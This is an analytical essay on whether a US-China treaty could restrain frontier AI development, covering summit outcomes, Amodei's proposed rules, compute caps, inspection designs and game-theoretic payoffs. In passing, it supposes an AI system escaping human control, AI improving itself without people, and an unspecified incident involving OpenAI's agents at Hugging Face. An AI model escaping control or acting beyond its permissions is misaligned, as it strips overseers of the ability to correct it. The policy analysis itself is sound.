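*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But it accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

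These pauses are moratoria, since each company can end its own whenever it likes. The companies stopped because of particular accidents or weaknesses and meant to resume once they had fixed the problems. A treaty that codified this behaviour would require developers to pause when their safeguards fail, but it would not limit how capable their models eventually become.

### What the two governments have agreed

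A company may pause while its government wants it to go faster, or another company may take its place, so a pause does not necessarily mean that the government has chosen restraint. Because a treaty binds states, what the US and Chinese governments would require of their companies matters more. Neither has announced a limit on how capable a model may be.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, around the time of his summit with President Xi Jinping (covered in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on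 brakes".

At that summit the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they had not said clearly which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November.

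The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether they exchanged these methods, or whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue.

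The talks instead produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but mentions no agreement about it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

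The understanding probably constrains neither army much today, because few generals would want a machine to start a war, but it could constrain them more later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still "involved", so a written agreement would have to define the word.

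Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), which found no details of them. In Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. These remarks leave it largely unclear which limits he would accept.

American policy on computer chips is easier to interpret because it holds China back and leaves American developers free. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition. Without a treaty, the United States would therefore probably keep building more powerful systems, with interruptions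 when something goes wrong.

### The case for starting at home

If treaties only codify restraint, people who want it should first change what each government wants. They would press for domestic rules, collect evidence of danger and persuade companies or states to hold back on their own. Diplomats could write the result into a treaty later.

Amodei's plan is a detailed version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how people build and govern it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to one from September in which he called for a slowdown. He wants American law to require developers of the most advanced models to

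- assess the risks before they start training a model, use it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents
- submit to tests and audits by the government or by outsiders it approves
- give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor
- meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities.

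Regulators could block a model that failed. Amodei considers a complete halt neither practical nor desirable, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic is itself trying a shorter waiting period of 14 days. Amodei has also called for global cooperation, so he does not oppose an international agreement, but none of these five rules depends on one.

Some experts on US-China relations also think domestic rules have to come first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise neither would have much to pass on. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

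Domestic rules can be ambitious. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without waiting for 2027.

The usual objection is that voluntary steps do not last. Tech Trenches says Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, so Anthropic would never have to keep it, and that the new pledge lasts only until Anthropic is satisfied. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic hopes to set an example for other companies while racing to build superintelligence, which he thinks encourages them to race too. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

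Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons is an encouraging precedent for unilateral restraint, but his officials thought those weapons nearly useless. Nobody in the American or Chinese government says that about AI. An American president who slowed AI development alone would give up something he valued while China kept going. A promise of restraint from the other side is most valuable in that situation.

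### The case for an early agreement

If treaties cause restraint, waiting for governments to agree with each other first wastes time. An early agreement could give each side some assurance about the other, establish inspectors and offices that outlast the leaders who signed it, and pressure states that stay out.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries would not have to trust each other to sign a workable pact. The pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and it would have to give each country enough confidence that the other was also holding back.

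Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a much more demanding proposal in November 2025, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and prohibited some kinds of AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times that many calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the treaty would be deep from its first day. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

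Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China currently allow, according to VOA. The United States does not want to give up its lead, and China, which is close enough to believe it can catch up, does not want to make that lead permanent. This is similar to Gray's view that rivals cannot agree on the limits they most need.

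The chip market is a reason to reach an agreement early. While a few suppliers outside China dominate the market, they can help count the chips and can refuse to supply a state that stays outside an agreement. Both become harder as China's own industry grows. Bessent says that China is probably many years behind in making chips, and that it has ordered few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own. Trump told reporters that if the United States refuses to sell chips, China will "make them themselves". But China's lag also makes an agreement less attractive to Washington today, because the United States can slow China down without accepting any limit itself.

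### Evidence of danger can make a treaty easier to keep

The two strategies are less opposed than they look, because work on the dangers of AI can change the kind of bargain two states face. Suppose that states A and B can each build a very powerful system or hold back, and that a system escaping human control would reduce each state's payoff by 20 points, whoever built it. The table shows A's expected payoff if A thinks such a disaster is impossible, and if A thinks it has a 30 percent chance of happening whenever at least one state builds.

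| What the states do | A thinks disaster impossible | A thinks the chance is 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Only A builds | 10 | 1 |
| Both build | 2 | −4.6 |
| Only B builds | 0 | −6 |

In the middle column, A does better by building, whatever B does, so only the fear of punishment could keep it to a treaty. In the right-hand column, A prefers to hold back if B does, because being ahead is not worth the risk, but it would still build if it expected B to build. In that case a treaty can work by assurance alone, and not much assurance is needed, because A will hold back if it thinks B is at least 32 percent likely to do the same.

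With these payoffs, the change happens when A puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent. The figure depends on invented numbers, but it helps explain why so much of the disagreement about treaties is about how dangerous AI is. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good". If he means it, he is in the middle column, and a treaty that limited American companies would need strong penalties. Someone who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues is far into the right-hand column.

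Both governments have to be convinced, and each may think that accidents happen only in the other's laboratories. The incident channel could help, even though it limits nothing. If American officials had to tell Beijing what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and Chinese officials had to report similar accidents, each side would learn that the other had reasons of its own to be careful. But governments may hide such accidents to avoid embarrassment, and reporting one reveals what a country's systems can do.

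### How deep a cap on training would be

Many proposals would limit the computation that developers may use to train a model. Suppose that a treaty fixes the cap at the size of today's largest training run, and that without it the largest run would grow fivefold every year. On the day the treaty takes effect, the cap requires no change, so governments' promises to comply would not show that the treaty restrains them. After one year, a state at the frontier must train with a fifth of the computation it would otherwise have used, and after three years with 1/125. The treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done, therefore grows each year even though the text stays the same.

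The temptation to cheat also grows. Secretly ignoring the cap would gain a developer little in the first months, but after three years it might let the developer build a model far beyond anything its rivals had. Penalties that were sufficient at the start may therefore become too weak, and compliance in the first year would be poor evidence of compliance in the third.

Better algorithms complicate this because they let developers train an equally good model with less computation. The table assumes that they cut the amount needed by two-thirds every year.

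| Years after the treaty | Largest run without a treaty | Largest run under the cap | What the capped run is worth in today's computation | Cap that would keep models at today's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 125 | 1 | 27 | 1/27 |

A fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. After three years, developers who complied could train a model that would take 27 times the cap to train with today's methods. A treaty meant to keep models at today's level would have to lower the cap every year, and by the third year it would require a 3,375-fold departure (125 × 27). Progress in algorithms might slow under a cap because researchers test many ideas on large runs, but they would also have more reason to look for more efficient methods.

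The fivefold annual growth is a guess about what would happen without a treaty. If a run costs $1 billion today and the price of computation falls by 30 percent a year, a run 125 times as large would cost about $43 billion in three years, and investors might refuse to pay. If the largest run would only have doubled every year, the cap would hold it to an eighth of the size it would otherwise have reached after three years, and much of the slowdown that people credited to the treaty would have happened anyway.

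The cap would also bind some states later than others. A country whose largest training run is a fifth the size of the leader's could keep scaling up for a year before reaching the limit. To the leader, this would look like a risk of being overtaken, although the follower would have to stop at the same point. China, as the follower, faced the reverse problem with the nuclear test ban, which preserved an American lead in test data.

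Amodei's waiting period becomes deeper in a different way, as AI research speeds up. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, using each to help build the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 percent, and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI systems speed up research so much that a generation takes only 30 days, a 90-day wait makes the cycle four times as long. The rule therefore constrains a company little at today's pace, but a great deal in the situation Amodei fears, when AI systems improve themselves without people. This makes the rule easy to sign early, but companies and governments would first be strongly tempted to break it when a breach mattered most.

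### Inspecting data centres and models

Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres without entering them. These buildings use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, need large cooling systems and show up on satellite images. But an outsider can't see what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and only the training counts towards the cap.

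To tell these apart, inspectors would need records of how the owner used the chips, and perhaps access to the model. What proves compliance may also help a rival, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. A thief who copied the model weights would have the result of a very expensive training run, and someone who saw the training methods could use them in their own country. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. A company that denies access to most of its own employees will not welcome inspectors from China.

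Several designs might ease the trade-off. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so nobody would have to hand over a model to a rival. The system would work somewhat like the factory-gate sensor from the INF talks, but it would have to resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart, which is harder than catching a careless company.

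Governments could also leave the closest inspection of each company to evaluators from its own country. American evaluators might work inside American companies, as Amodei proposes, and Chinese evaluators inside Chinese ones, while the two governments exchanged only the evaluators' conclusions. This would protect secrets well, but it would give little assurance to a government that suspects the other of helping its companies cheat.

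Better algorithms also make inspection harder. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls to a third every year, it will need only about 3,700 in three years, and a site that small is much easier to hide. In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model, even catching every failed attempt is not enough once a cheat's chance of success in each period rises above about 37 percent. A cap that inspectors can verify when governments sign it may therefore become unverifiable within a few years, unless inspectors also count chips closely and know where earlier ones went.

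### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects to treating AI as a weapon at all. AI does differ from missiles in several ways, most of which make an AI treaty harder to write or to keep.

Missiles have no civilian use, so only the military loses anything when they are eliminated. Governments want advanced AI for medicine, science and economic growth as well as for war, so a cap on training would require them to give up some civilian benefits even if every rival complied. Nuclear and chemical technology also have civilian uses, but treaties could separate those fairly well from weapons, for example by allowing chemical plants to make pesticides but not to fill shells. An AI model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison, and a limit on training would restrict both uses.

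Private companies develop the leading American models, whereas governments controlled nearly all the weapons in the earlier treaties. A government that signed an AI treaty would have to pass laws, license companies and probably pay for inspectors before it could keep its promise. Companies could lobby against the treaty or move abroad. Trump has said that he will not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, which would make the companies easier to regulate if he wanted to. Private ownership helps verification in one way, because employees can resign and talk to journalists more safely than the staff of a secret weapons laboratory can.

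An AI agreement would also have no stockpile to destroy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors could track the tonnes of weapons remaining until they reached zero. Deleting a model proves little, because its owner may have kept a copy on a few hard drives. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. Chips are the closest thing to a stockpile, and inspectors can count them, but owners would not agree to destroy chips that they use to earn money by running permitted models.

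If an AI treaty caps training but lets countries keep buying chips for other purposes, a state that leaves after three years could start a vastly larger training run almost at once. When the INF Treaty ended, the United States needed years to deploy new missiles. The remaining members of an AI treaty might have only months to respond, so notice periods would matter much more than they have in weapons treaties.

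Germs resemble AI more closely than missiles do, since germs can spread by themselves, small laboratories can work on them, and research into them is valuable. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging model for an AI agreement because the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

### Questions to put to a proposed text

The answers to the following questions would help a reader judge whether an AI agreement is likely to change anything.

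- What would each party do over the next three years without it? Chip orders, construction plans and budgets are better evidence than speeches. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI does badly here, since neither government had announced that it wanted machines to start major operations.
- Does the text become more demanding with time? If it does, the penalties and inspections should become stronger on the same schedule, and early compliance should impress nobody.
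- Would each government hold back if it were certain that the other would? If so, inspections may be enough. If one of them would rather race ahead alone, the text needs penalties that it would actually fear.
- How long would a breach stay hidden, and how long would the cheat need to profit from it? A training run may take months, so monthly reports could be useful where yearly ones would come too late.
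- What else would inspectors learn? A text that requires access to model weights will probably fail unless it also says who holds them and where.
- Which laws must each party pass, and who could repeal them? An agreement that only the current leaders support, with no law or agency behind it, may end with them.
- Who can change the limits as algorithms improve? If every party has to consent each time, one that benefits from an outdated cap can block any change.
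- What could a party do on the day after it left? The more chips and trained staff it has kept, the less protection the treaty leaves behind.
- What would a country lose by staying out? If the answer is access to advanced chips, the text has some hold over holdouts, at least until they can make their own.
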